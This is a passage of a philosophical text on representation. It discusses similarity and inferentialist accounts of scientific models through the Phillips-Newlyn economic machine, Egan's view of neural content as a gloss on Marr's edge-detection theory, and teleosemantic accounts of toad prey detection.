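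But some models are much worse than this. Suppose an economist misreads all her figures and sets every valve wrongly, so that nothing in the machine's behaviour matches anything she cares about in the economy. We would naturally say that her machine misrepresents the economy, which requires it to represent the economy, yet the relevant similarities are missing. Chakravartty thinks there is no fact about whether such a model counts as a representation, and that philosophers can use the term as suits their purposes. We can speak that way, but her forecasts were about this particular economy, and it is difficult to say what she got wrong if there is no fact about whether her machine represented it.

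Sometimes the target doesn't exist. Nineteenth-century physicists built mechanical models of the ether, a medium they thought carried light, but there was no ether for the models to be similar to. A lecturer could also set up the Phillips-Newlyn machine for an invented country and ask students what a tax cut would do there. Suárez says that representing something fictional is no different in kind from representing something real. Chakravartty points out that we could instead say the physicists had a model of the ether that turned out not to represent anything.

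Suárez's view has its own difficulty with these cases, because representational force is supposed to point towards a target, and here the target doesn't exist. He can say that the force depends on what the physicists had in mind, but then he needs to explain how people can think about things that don't exist. Neither his account nor similarity theories solve this very old problem.

### Why structural correspondence comes cheaply

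Similarity of structure has seemed more promising than similarity in general, because mathematicians can define it exactly. Let R be a relation between parts of the vehicle and let S be a relation between parts of the target. Let f be a map that assigns a part of the target to each part of the vehicle. Then f preserves the structure if, for any parts a and b,

R(a, b) holds only if S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

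A map like this is a *homomorphism*. It is also an *isomorphism* if it pairs off the parts one to one, with none left over on either side, and if S(f(a), f(b)) holds only when R(a, b) does. In the Phillips-Newlyn machine, R(a, b) could mean that pipe a carries less water than pipe b, and S(x, y) that x is a smaller yearly flow of money than y. The map f takes the saving pipe to saving, the import pipe to imports, and so on. If f preserves the structure, an economist who finds less water in the import pipe than in the saving pipe can conclude that the country spends less on imports than it saves.

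But correspondences like this are everywhere. Suppose three of the pipes carry one, two and three litres a minute, and three children in the next house are four, seven and nine years old. The pipes can be paired with the children in order, from the smallest flow and the youngest child to the largest flow and the eldest. They can be paired in the same way with any three things that differ in height, price or weight. So the machine's pipes correspond to the children's ages, though nobody could learn a child's age by looking at the machine.

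Preserving the order is much less trivial for a map chosen in advance. Someone who paired the three pipes with the three children at random would have a one in six chance of preserving the order. With ten of each, only one of the 3,628,800 possible pairings preserves it. If an economist decides beforehand which pipe stands for which flow of money, and all ten turn out to be in the right order, that is very unlikely to be luck.

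The mathematician Max Newman made a more general objection in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's argument that physics gives us knowledge only of the structure of the world outside our experience. Newman objected that almost anything has a given structure if we are free to choose the relations as well as the map. We can pair the parts of the vehicle, in any way we like, with the members of any collection of the same size. We can then define S to hold between two members exactly when R holds between the parts paired with them, which gives the collection the same structure as the vehicle. So if we know only that *some* relation gives the world this structure, we know hardly more than how many things the world contains.

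A milder form of the problem arises for ordinary physical objects, even with perfectly natural relations. Suárez notes that we could treat the Forth Rail Bridge as a structure of beams, related by how often they cross, or as a structure of the points where beams meet. There are more of these points than beams, so the two structures can't be isomorphic. Whether a drawing has the same structure as the bridge therefore depends on how we divide the bridge up.

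The usual remedy is to specify the parts, the relations and the map for reasons other than producing a match. Economists do this with the Phillips-Newlyn machine when they decide what each pipe stands for. This supports Suárez's view that structure doesn't make the machine a representation, because the correspondence only becomes informative after people have settled what stands for what. But once they have settled that, whether the machine corresponds to the economy no longer depends on them.

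### Why do the inferences come out right?

Suppose the government does spend an extra £10 million and national income rises by about £25 million. Suppose also that the economist has similar success when she uses the machine to predict the effects of a tax cut and a fall in exports. She could draw these conclusions from the machine because it meets Suárez's two conditions, but that doesn't explain why the conclusions were true.

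Chakravartty asks whether such success would have to be a miracle if there were no similarity between a model and its target. He says that even a model that scientists use purely as a tool must agree with its target in the values of certain quantities, or nobody would bother with it. He also quotes Suárez's own remark that a vehicle must hold "some particular relationship" to its target if we are to learn about the target by investigating the vehicle.

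Poznic concludes from the same considerations that similarity is more fundamental than inferential capacity, because similarity can explain why models have that capacity. He makes a similar point about Gabriele Contessa, whose account is based on users' interpretations of a model in terms of its target. An interpretation may explain why the economist can infer an amount of money from the water, but not why that amount is correct.

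Suárez defines accuracy without mentioning mirroring or resemblance. On his view, a representation is true if it licenses no inferences to false conclusions, and complete if it also licenses inferences to all the truths about its target. But this defines an accurate model as one that leads only to true conclusions, so it can't also explain why a particular model leads to them.

Hudson thinks Suárez himself feels the need for something more. Suárez says that predator and prey numbers might satisfy the Lotka-Volterra equations by coincidence, in which case the equations wouldn't explain why the numbers rise and fall together. Hudson takes this to mean that a good model must correspond to something in the world, which he says "sounds like an abandonment of inferentialism".

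Hudson's conclusion is too quick. Suárez can say that a correspondence explains the machine's success but doesn't make the machine a representation of the economy, much as Callender and Cohen treat similarity as a practical aid. According to an abstract of *The Pragmatics of Scientific Representation* (Suárez 2002), his view explains why different means succeed in their proper domains. That seems overstated, because his two conditions don't mention any particular means, but they are compatible with such an explanation.

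Suárez can add that one explanation needn't cover all models. He expects some stronger condition to hold in each case, such as similarity in one and isomorphism in another. Chakravartty replies that any such relation will be an instance of similarity, because he counts two things as similar whenever they share some properties. This makes his claim hard to refute but rather uninformative. Someone who asks why the machine's predictions come true learns little from hearing that the machine and the economy have something in common. A useful answer would say what they have in common, and that may well be different for a scale model, a graph and a hydraulic machine.

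### Justifying inferences without a relation

A more radical reply is that inferences from models need no supporting relation between model and target. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, call their position *thoroughgoing inferentialism*. They drop Suárez's requirement of representational force and say that a model is a scientific representation of a target if and only if scientists can justifiably draw conclusions from it that answer questions about the target.

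They then describe what goes into such a justification. With the Phillips-Newlyn machine, the economist's conclusions have to answer her question about spending and income. She needs good reasons for treating a given pipe as imports or savings, and reliable figures from which to set the valves. Income in the machine must actually rise by the amount she says. There must also be no *defeaters*, meaning facts that refute her conclusion or undermine her reasons for it. For instance, if the country's factories were already working at full capacity, the extra spending might mostly raise prices, and she shouldn't draw the conclusion.

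Khalifa and colleagues develop this account with the Lotka-Volterra equations:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. Both numbers stay constant if y = α/β and x = γ/δ, because each right-hand side is then zero. An ecologist might infer that, under certain conditions, real populations of predators and prey would be stable. To justify this inference, she has to defend her reading of the symbols. For example, the term αx implies that prey without predators would multiply forever, which no real species does. Khalifa and colleagues can't see how it would help her to add that the term βxy is *similar* to the relationship between predators and prey.

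Their account also fits the case of ecologists who applied the equations to Canadian lynx and rabbits, using a fur company's records. In some results, the rabbit figures fitted the predator equation better than the prey equation, and ecologists joked that the rabbits were eating the lynx. The argument over what had gone wrong was about symbols, measurements and assumptions, not the nature of representation.

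Khalifa and colleagues compare the word "represents" with the word "true". Saying "everything Smith says is true" lets us endorse all of Smith's claims without repeating them. On their view, a scientist who says that a model represents an economy is similarly endorsing a body of inferences from the model to the economy, rather than describing a relation between the two.

Thoroughgoing inferentialism has more trouble than Suárez's view with very bad models. Khalifa and colleagues say that a model that justifies no relevant conclusions about a target doesn't represent that target. If the economist set all her valves wrongly, her machine would therefore represent nothing, but the obvious complaint is that it misrepresents the economy.

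Khalifa and colleagues also have to answer what they call the *smuggling objection*. Treating a pipe as imports looks very much like making the pipe represent imports, so their account may assume representation from the start. They reply that the economist is connecting the pipe with the word "imports", and that their account is entitled to assume that words refer to things. That assumption is fair in a theory of scientific models, but it means the theory can't be extended to explain how words refer, and the theory wouldn't help explain representation in a creature that has no language.

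The three philosophers had accused Jesús Zamora Bonilla's earlier work with Xavier de Donato of smuggling. In *Models, representation, and idealization* (2025), he replies that even the step from the economy to the machine is an inference. On his account, the economist starts with figures about the economy, turns them into settings for the machine, works out the result and turns that back into a claim about the economy. She is conjecturing that the machine will be reliable, and she can test this only by seeing whether its predictions come true. He concludes that we learn from the world which models work, and don't really learn about the world from models.

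These are good accounts of how scientists find out that they can trust a model. The economist may be fully justified in trusting the machine because it has a long record of success and no known defeaters, but we can still ask why it has been so successful. Zamora Bonilla himself says that when a model supports many successful inferences, we infer that it is probably an accurate representation of the relevant part of the world. It is hard to see why this inference would be reasonable unless the model's accuracy helped to explain its success.

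Khalifa and colleagues come close to the same admission in a note. They say that justified inferences about the parts of a model and the parts of its target pick out homomorphisms, but only as a consequence of the justification. The justification doesn't give the economy its structure, though. Any structure the economy shares with the machine was there before anybody built the machine, even if scientists have to justify their inferences before they are entitled to say that the two share it.

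### What the machine and the economy have in common

The badly set machine and the lecturer's invented country are counterexamples to the claim that nothing can represent an economy without being similar to it. Chakravartty is prepared to retreat to the claim that *accurate* representation requires similarity, which is much easier to defend. Suárez's arguments about direction, error and missing targets don't count against this narrower claim.

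Even so, this explanation can become trivial without some care. If all the economist's predictions come true, it follows that the changes she makes to the machine are matched by changes in the economy. This is a structural correspondence of a sort, but pointing it out only repeats that her predictions come true. To explain why they come true, we have to mention something further.

A printed table could list how much income rose in past years for each amount of extra government spending. As long as conditions stay the same, its predictions may be as good as the machine's. But if households begin to save more, so that only 50% of any extra income returns as domestic spending, the table still gives £25 million for an extra £10 million of government spending. The economist can adjust the machine's saving valve and find that income rises by £10 million/(1 − 0.5), or £20 million.

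If income in the country does rise by about £20 million, a similarity of structure is a good explanation of why the machine succeeded where the table failed. In the economy, as in the machine, part of each addition to income is spent again, and saving reduces that part. The economist had settled which pipe stood for saving before she made the prediction, so this isn't one of the trivial matches that can be found between any two collections. Extra saving would have this effect on the economy even if nobody had ever built a model of it.

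Suárez can accept this explanation and call the similarity a means of representation. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord can count the similarity among the things the economist is entitled to infer. But neither theory replaces the explanation. So a deflationary account may well be right about what it is for the machine to represent an economy, even though people who rely on the machine still depend for their success on a real relation between it and the economy.

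We can separate these questions neatly because economists decide what the pipes stand for, whereas no one decides this for the cells in an animal's brain.

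## An edge detector in the visual system, and content as a gloss

When someone looks at a dark doorway in a pale wall, the light reaching her eyes changes sharply where the wall stops. In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr set out a theory of how the visual system finds such changes. Scientists who use theories like his often say that a state of the visual system represents an edge, though the viewer doesn't know that the state exists. Egan argues that "represents an edge" is only a gloss on Marr's theory, which doesn't need that description to explain what the visual system does.

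### How to find an edge

We can treat the image on the retina as a grid of numbers, one for the amount of light at each point. According to Marr, the visual system smooths this image, takes its second derivative (how fast the rate of change in brightness is changing) and finds where the result changes sign.

A single row of points shows how this works, if we leave out the smoothing. Suppose the light intensities along the row are

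10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50.

The edge lies between the third point and the fourth. For each point with a neighbour on both sides, we multiply the left neighbour by 1, the point itself by −2 and the right neighbour by 1, and add up the results. The third point gives 10 − 20 + 50 = 40, and the fourth gives 10 − 100 + 50 = −40. The second and fifth points have the same intensity as their neighbours, so they give 0. The output is therefore

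0, 40, −40, 0,

and it changes sign exactly where the edge is.

This works because the steps from each intensity to the next are 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, and the weights 1, −2 and 1 give the differences between successive steps. Brightness changes fastest at the edge, so the steps get bigger on the way to it and smaller afterwards. Adding the same amount of light everywhere doesn't change the output. A steady brightening, such as 10, 20, 30, 40, gives an output of 0 because its steps are equal.

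Smoothing matters because real images contain stray values. If one point in a row of 10s has an intensity of 14, the outputs around it are 4, −8 and 4, which change sign twice although there is no edge. Marr's filter reduces the effect of such values by replacing each intensity with a weighted average of the intensities around it. Nearer points count for more, following the bell-shaped curve known as a Gaussian. The whole calculation is

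∇²(G ∗ I), where ∇² = ∂²/∂x² + ∂²/∂y².

Here I is the image, G is the Gaussian, ∗ stands for the averaging, and ∇² is the Laplacian, which adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. A place where the result changes sign is a *zero-crossing*. Egan (2013) explains in *How to think about mental content* that Marr and Ellen Hildreth used zero-crossings to detect edges because they correspond to sharp changes of intensity in the image. Such a change often comes from the boundary of an object, but can also come from a shadow or a painted line.

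### The theory and the gloss

There are many informal ways to describe what this filter does, but Marr thought the mathematical description was the one that mattered for the theory. Egan builds her account on it.

Neurons don't contain numbers, so the theory has to connect the mathematics with something physical. Egan does this with two mappings. The first groups neural states into the kinds that affect the processing, for example by firing rate. These kinds are the vehicles. The second assigns numbers to the vehicles. A group of neurons computes the simple filter if states that map to 10, 10 and 50 cause a state that maps to 40, and so on for other values. Egan calls the numbers *mathematical content* and calls content such as "edge" or "shadow" *cognitive content*.

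In our surroundings, zero-crossings usually correspond to the edges of objects, because solid objects tend to differ in brightness from what is behind them. Computing second derivatives helps people find a doorway only because of this correspondence. Egan includes facts like this in the theory and calls them its *ecological component*. She thinks these facts and the description of the mechanism are enough to explain why people usually see what is where and why they occasionally fail.

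The gloss is an addition to this explanation, and Egan describes several uses for it. Marr wanted to explain how we see things, and "seeing" already describes us as representing the world. Saying that a neural state represents an edge connects his mathematics with what he set out to explain. It also lets us count the filter's responses as accurate when edges cause them and as mistakes when something else does. The gloss can also serve as a placeholder while the theory is incomplete, since a scientist may call a structure an "edge" before she knows how the visual system produces it.

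Egan generalises from cases like this in her 2025 book. She claims that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. She also denies that there is a special relation of representing, and holds that people always attribute content for some purpose.

This doesn't leave scientists as free as the diners were with their salt shaker. Egan says we could justifiably interpret a system's states as representing stock prices only if they tracked the market, which would require a causal connection, barring a miracle. So she requires a real relation between the neural state and edges, but denies that it is enough to settle the state's content, mainly because several contents usually fit the relation equally well.

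Noam Chomsky takes the more extreme view that "represents an edge" is just a convenient name for a type of internal structure, which isn't a representation of anything. Egan agrees that such talk belongs to the informal presentation of a theory, but she thinks Chomsky's view can't explain how the theory is about seeing. In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen criticises Egan from the opposite side. He welcomes her distinction between mathematical and cognitive content but doesn't accept that cognitive content is a mere gloss. In *Reply to Matthen*, Egan says that a theory of a cognitive capacity must at some point "double back" to the original commonsense questions, and that cognitive content serves this purpose.

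### The same filter in hearing

Suppose the numbers 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 are the loudness of a sound at six successive moments. The weights 1, −2 and 1 give the same output as before, but the change of sign now marks when a noise begins. Egan says that Marr's filter would compute the same function in an auditory system or in a brain in a vat, and that each sense may well have a filter like it. The mathematical content would be the same in each case, but we would gloss the visual state as representing an edge and the auditory state as representing the start of a noise.

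Egan is arguing against a view she attributes to Jerry Fodor, that the states in a cognitive theory have their contents essentially, so a state with a different content would be a different kind of state. If Marr's theory classifies states by their mathematics, the view is wrong about that theory.

Orlandi objects that this begs the question. The visual and auditory filters may compute the same function, but it doesn't follow that their states are of the same kind. An aneroid barometer, which measures air pressure, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it is used to measure and in what context. A realist could likewise say that what matters about the visual state is what it represents in the visual system.

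The realist doesn't need to win this argument. A woman with a brother really is his sister, even though she might have been an only child. In the same way, the visual state may really represent an edge even if an identical state in another system would represent a sound. The example of hearing is a good objection to Fodor's view, but it doesn't show that content depends on anyone's purposes.

### Why does the mathematics fit?

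Orlandi also asks why the mapping from neural states to a mathematical function captures how the system works and predicts what it will do. A realist would answer that the system really computes with vehicles that have content.

For the simple filter, the wiring explains why the mathematical description is accurate, and it would do so even if the filter's activity represented nothing. If a neuron receives an excitatory signal from each of two nearby points and an inhibitory signal, twice as strong, from the point between them, its firing will rise above and fall below its resting rate as the weights 1, −2 and 1 require.

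Brains presumably have this wiring partly because finding edges was useful to our ancestors. Some realists think this kind of history is what gives a state its content. Egan accepts that natural selection produced the fit between brains and their surroundings, but she thinks a scientist studying how vision works now may have little use for knowing what a state was selected to do.

Orlandi doubts that mathematical content is really content. Egan compares it with measurement. When we say a stone has a mass of seven grams, we use the number seven to pick out a physical property, but the stone isn't about the number seven. Likewise, mapping a neuron's state to the number 40 doesn't make the state about 40. Egan herself says there is little point in asking whether neural structures really represent particular vectors. If that is right, her "theory proper" contains no content in the ordinary sense,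 only causes that we describe with numbers.

Even which mathematical function a system computes may depend on more than its causal workings. Suppose an electrical gate gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same gate computes OR, because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes two scenarios in which the same gate contributes to a capacity for movement. In one, only the OR reading explains the capacity, and in the other, only the AND reading does. He argues that if computational theories don't distinguish these explanations, mathematical content is as much a gloss as cognitive content.

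Egan could accept this without giving up much, since the voltages and firing rates would have the same effects whatever we called them. But it would weaken her argument from hearing. She assumes that we can say what function a filter computes without considering what it does for the rest of the system, and we apparently can't do that for Shagrir's gate.

### Finding the vehicles

Mace and Roskies argue that scientists can't separate the theory from the gloss, because they need content to find the vehicles. Nothing marks out which of the brain's many signals matter. An experimenter shows an animal an edge, looks for activity that accompanies it and provisionally takes this activity to represent the edge. Later results may lead her to revise the content, the vehicle or both. For instance, she may decide that the timing of a neuron's spikes matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle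 is a population of neurons rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies think Egan leaves content out of the theory only to avoid having to explain it.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan accepts Mace and Roskies' description of the research but not their conclusion. The edge that the experimenter shows the animal is an experimental variable, and its relation to the neural activity belongs to the theory. Egan says such variables help determine content but aren't content themselves. A guess about content may also lead a scientist to a vehicle without being part of her final account of it.

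Egan is right that correlating with edges is different from representing them. If a neuron fires when an edge is present, its firing is correlated with edges, but a correlation is neither accurate nor mistaken. Saying that the firing *represents* an edge adds that something has gone wrong when the neuron fires and there is no edge, and the experimenter doesn't need that claim to find the neuron.

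A commenter on Egan's summary of her book raises a harder problem. The neuron's firing is correlated with many things, including the edge, the light that travels from it and the image on the retina. A theorist picks one of these correlations based on what she wants to explain, and Egan grants that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic. The commenter concludes that our purposes shape the theory just as much as they shape the gloss. Egan answers that the explanation still needn't mention content.

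This is a fair answer. A doctor may study the heart because people want to stay alive, but whether a valve leaks doesn't depend on what people want. But a realist can say the same about content. Our interests lead us to study vision rather than how much energy neurons use, yet once we study vision, it may simply be a fact that a certain state represents an edge.

### Would the view collapse into another one?

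Neander argues that Egan's position is unstable for reasons like this. She compares it with eliminativism and with two views on which aboutness is real. Dualists think aboutness is a basic feature of the universe, and naturalists think it exists because of non-intentional facts. Neander doubts there is room for a fourth view.

Neander thinks that if talk of content will always be useful in explaining how we see, it is reasonable to conclude that content is real, as naturalists say. Different research methods might lead scientists to ascribe different contents to the same state, but she suggests that the state might really have both contents, each relative to a different method.

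A defender of Egan can reply that we may need a way of talking even if it doesn't describe any further property of the brain. We interpret neural processes in terms of edges because we began by asking how people see edges, and we will need that interpretation as long as we ask that question. The defender may add that it is reasonable to be a realist about computation but not about content, because philosophers have promising accounts of what it is for a physical system to compute something but, after decades of trying, no satisfactory account of content.

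This reply shows that Egan's position is coherent, but it gives us less reason to think the position is true. A long record of failure is a better reason to suspend judgment than to deny that there is anything to find. In the comments on Neander's paper, Egan says she is agnostic about whether a naturalistic theory of content will succeed, but she thinks scientists would need a gloss even if it did. She explains that the conditions for having content might be too complicated to help us understand meaning, and that mindless things, such as plants with internal clocks, might also meet them.

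Neander says that if talk of content will not always be useful, Egan is just a patient eliminativist. Egan replies that we will need talk of content for as long as we think of ourselves as creatures who solve problems and make mistakes. Ramsey makes a similar charge, and his earlier work suggests a reason for it. He says that if a state only links causes to effects, like a relay in an electrical circuit, calling it a representation explains representation away. Egan says that representations differ from mere relays because a mapping assigns contents to them. But she puts those contents in the gloss, so the theory itself describes only relays.

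When a steam engine speeds up, a pair of spinning arms on its governor rises and closes a valve, which slows the engine down. Philosophers disagree about whether the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Egan says her account has no implications for cases like this, because it is only about theories that explain cognitive capacities. She therefore doesn't have to say that representations are everywhere. But then the difference between the governor and the edge detector seems to be that we already describe the edge detector, and not the governor, as part of a system that sees.

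Egan doesn't mind that her theory leaves out content, because successful explanations often leave things out in this way. When biochemists explained life in terms of molecules, they left out the vital force that people had believed in.

The comparison is apt, but it may help the realist more than it helps Egan. Biochemists rejected the vital force without concluding that nothing is alive. Trees and dogs are alive because of their chemistry, whatever anyone's purposes are. A realist can say that the neural state likewise represents an edge because of its causes, effects and history, with no extra ingredient. Egan can resist this only by arguing that these facts don't fix a single content, so her case against realism depends heavily on the problem of indeterminacy.

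Neander's worry about dualism is a version of the regress of glosses, since the scientists' aims are themselves about something. Egan replies that her theory covers only how cognitive scientists ascribe content, not what content really is. Neander points out that it then isn't an alternative to dualism, eliminativism or naturalism, which do address that question. Egan's restriction avoids the regress but leaves the scientists' own thoughts unexplained. Her 2025 book also treats everyday talk of beliefs as a gloss, which brings the regress back.

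### Is seeing an edge contentless?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend *radical enactivism*, the view that not all cognition involves inner states with content. They argue that a correlation between two things, even one with a biological use, doesn't make one a true or false representation of the other. Egan reports that they think anyone who accepts this must give up content, hope for another naturalistic explanation of it, or treat it as basic. She proposes to keep content but confine it to the gloss.

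In *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, Hutto and Myin reply that this supports their own view that some forms of cognition have no content. People posited mental representations because they thought content helped to explain what the mind does. If content explains nothing, there is little reason to posit them.

Egan can say that the edge detector still has vehicles, and that these are real and causally important. But Hutto and Myin's conclusion is compatible with this, since a brain could carry out complicated computations even if none of its states had accuracy conditions. Animals found their way around obstacles long before there were scientists to supply a gloss. We can now apply our gloss to those animals and say that some of their neural states were accurate and others mistaken, but for Egan the causes and correlations already fully explained what the animals did.

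Hutto and Myin seem to be right that if Egan's account is correct, early visual processing has no content apart from our descriptions of it. Much of their remaining disagreement with her is about whether it is worth still calling the vehicles representations. The conclusion doesn't automatically extend to a person's belief that there is a doorway in front of her, since the filter is only a small part of what happens when she sees one.

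### What do researchers mean by "representation"?

Egan says she is describing what cognitive scientists actually do, but some critics disagree. William Bechtel, citing research on how rats navigate, argues that neuroscientists are trying to find out what neural processes represent. Egan replies that they are trying to find out what makes cells fire and how the firing affects behaviour. She thinks that once they know this, saying that the cells represent something adds nothing of theoretical importance.

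Michael Rescorla's example, Bayesian models of perception, is harder for Egan to accommodate. These models treat the visual system as estimating properties, such as an object's shape, from uncertain evidence. According to Rescorla, they identify perceptual states by what the states are estimates of, so content is part of the explanation. Egan answers that the models don't yet describe any internal structures or processes, and that until they do, we can't tell whether they need content. She may be right, but scientists now give explanations that mention content, so her claim that it is dispensable is partly a prediction.

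In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed researchers. They advertised the survey online and sent 14,338 emails, and 736 people completed it. After exclusions, they analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States.

Each participant read four short descriptions of experiments in which scientists recorded brain activity in people looking at pictures, for example of faces and houses. The participant then rated six statements on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The statements were that the brain activity *represents* the stimulus, *carries information* about it, is *about* it, *responds* to it, *processes* it and *identifies* it. In three of the studies, Favela and Machery gave different participants different versions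 of the description.

| What the study examined | What neuroscientists and psychologists answered |
|---|---|
| Activity in a single neuron or in a whole brain area | Made very little difference |
| An area that responds only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces; there was no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| A mere correlation, or an area with a role in a larger network | No evidence of an effect on "represents" |
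| An area for faces that responds once to a house | On average, they declined to call the response a mistake |

In the first three studies, neuroscientists and psychologists generally agreed that the brain activity responded to the stimulus, processed it and carried information about it. Their answers on whether it represented the stimulus clustered around the midpoint between agreement and disagreement. Yet a very large majority said that cognition involves representations. Favela and Machery conclude that researchers are unsure what makes brain activity a representation, and that scientists might need to reform the concept or drop it.

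The preference for causal descriptions is roughly what we would expect on Egan's view. If scientists explain mostly with causes and correlations, it makes sense that they readily accept "responds" but hesitate over "represents". But a realist could say that the researchers hesitated because the descriptions were short and left out facts that matter to content. An area that responds to faces might represent faces or only some feature they share, and one experiment wouldn't settle which.

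Egan's account predicts, more specifically, that scientists will ascribe different contents to the same activity when they are trying to explain different things. The survey didn't test this, because it varied the facts about the brain rather than the purpose of the explanation. The answers about mistakes are also awkward for her, since the gloss is partly meant to separate accurate responses from mistaken ones. They are at least as awkward for philosophers who think that nothing counts as a representation unless it can misrepresent. But some participants may have taken a single response to a house to be random noise rather than an error.

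Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, argues that its design doesn't suit its purpose and that the call to reform or eliminate the concept relies on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* argues that talk of representation helps scientists build and understand causal models of the brain, whether or not it refers to any special property. If so, the concept could be useful even if it is vague. For example, activity in the brain area that responds to faces is also correlated with many other things. Saying that the area represents faces singles out one of these relationships for attention. A scientist can do this successfully without being able to say whether an unfamiliar case counts as a representation.

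So the survey gives some support to Egan's view of how scientists talk, but it can't show whether their explanations would work equally well without content. To find out, we would have to examine the explanations one at a time. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) takes this approach and argues, against Egan, that content has an explanatory role. It also proposes principles for identifying the studies in which content plays that role. Animals that are easy to fool make good test cases. A purely causal account can explain why a toad snaps at a piece of cardboard, but it is less clear that it can explain why the snap is a mistake.

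## A toad that snaps at worm-shaped things, and content from function

Common toads eat small animals that move, and people can easily fool them. The neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues moved black shapes past toads, counted how often the toads turned towards them and recorded which brain cells fired. Philosophers disagree about what some of these cells represent. Nobody gave the cells a meaning, yet a toad that snaps at a strip of cardboard seems to have made a mistake.

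### Worms and antiworms

*Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System* (Ewert, Borchers and Wietersheim, 1978) analyses experiments on how 20 toads responded to moving shapes. The basic shape was a black square with sides of 2.5 millimetres, which moved around the toad at a distance of 7 centimetres. The experimenters also used strips of the same width that were up to ten times as long. Some strips moved lengthwise, like a crawling worm. Others, which the laboratory called "antiworms", moved broadside, like an upright worm sliding sideways. The toads turned more often towards worms than towards antiworms of the same size, and the longer an antiworm was, the less they responded to it.

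To a toad, a horizontal strip counts as a worm if it moves sideways and as an antiworm if it moves up or down, as Ewert explains in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*. Young toads tell the two apart after they change from tadpoles, even if they have never caught anything.

Ewert and colleagues measured the preference with the formula

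D = (W − A)/(W + A),

where W is the average response to a worm and A the average response to an antiworm of the same size. If a toad turned 30 times a minute towards the worm and 10 times towards the antiworm, D would be 20/40, or 0.5. A toad that responded only to worms would score 1, and a toad with no preference would score 0.

They then compared the toads' behaviour with the firing of six types of cell, three in the retina and three in the brain. When the shapes were worms, the firing of all six types had a correlation of 0.9 with the behaviour, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the shapes were antiworms, five of the types had correlations between 0.2 and 0.8, but T5.2 cells, which are in the optic tectum, a region of the midbrain, again had a correlation of 0.9.

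Later recordings from freely moving toads showed the same link. A T5.2 cell fired rapidly just before the toad turned towards a worm. When an antiworm appeared, the cell fired only once or twice and the toad stayed still. Ewert also reports that electrical stimulation near these cells makes a toad try to catch prey when there is none.

The preference for worms depends on a balance between cells that excite the T5.2 cells and cells that inhibit them (Collier 2018, *Seeing Past Causes*). The inhibiting cells are in the pretectal thalamus and are sensitive to antiworms. When Ewert's group damaged this region, T5.2 cells fired strongly at antiworms too, and the toads treated anything that moved as prey.

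Ewert calls T5.2 cells "prey detectors" rather than "worm detectors" because they respond most strongly to worm-like shapes but also respond to others. On his account, their firing reflects the probability that an object belongs to the toad's category of prey. But he determines what is in that category by seeing what toads try to catch, so it includes cardboard strips, which no toad could live on. His term therefore doesn't settle whether the firing represents food or just a small, elongated moving object.

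### How a function allows for error

On a simple causal theory, T5.2 activity represents whatever causes it. Both worms and cardboard strips cause it, so it would represent "a worm or a cardboard strip", and the toad would not be mistaken when it snapped at cardboard. The same would be true of anything else that caused the activity, so the theory can't explain how the toad could ever be wrong. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

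*Teleosemantic* theories try to solve the problem by appealing to biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. On the usual account, this history makes pumping the heart's function, and a diseased heart still has that function even if it can't pump. Similarly, a brain state could have the function of occurring when a certain thing is present, even if it sometimes occurs when that thing is absent. Natural selection has no intentions, so this kind of content would not depend on anyone interpreting the state.

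Teleosemantic theorists disagree about which part of the toad's history matters. Ruth Millikan thinks of a representation as a message from a *producer* to a *consumer*. Vervet monkeys, for example, run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. Papineau explains in *Teleosemantics* that each call is true when the hearers' response to it would help them survive. Looking up is useful if there is an eagle, so the call that makes them look up means that there is an eagle.

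In the toad, the visual system is the producer, and the mechanisms that make the toad turn and snap are the consumer. Those mechanisms helped the toad's ancestors when there was food where they snapped. On Millikan's theory, T5.2 activity therefore represents food at a certain place. If the toad snaps at a cardboard strip, the activity misrepresents the strip as food. Such errors could be common, since her theory requires only that food was there often enough for the ancestors to benefit.

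The ancestors needed much more than food. An infected fly would have done a frog no good, and neither would a healthy one if a crow was waiting close by. Neander therefore objected that, on Millikan's theory, the frog would represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if something that reached the eye carried information about infections and crows. This reply seems reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on what the producer can detect, which is where Neander thinks a theory of content should start.

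### What the cells can respond to

Neander argues that natural selection can favour a sensitivity only if some ancestors had it. Toads' visual systems are sensitive to shape and movement but have never been sensitive to nutritional value. Selection favoured the sensitivity to shape and movement because worm-shaped moving things were often good to eat. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what the system has the function of responding to, so T5.2 activity represents a worm-like moving thing at a certain place.

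The light that reaches the toad's eye from the worm also causes the activity, so Neander has to explain why the activity doesn't represent the light. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the worm, and not the other way round.

If a cardboard strip moves lengthwise past a healthy toad, Neander's theory implies that the toad's visual system represents it correctly. The toad gets no meal, but it hasn't misperceived anything. The same is true when a toad snaps at the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which toads find distasteful. Misrepresentation happens when the cells fire at the wrong sort of shape, for example when a toad with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand. It would also happen if an electrode made the cells fire when nothing was there.

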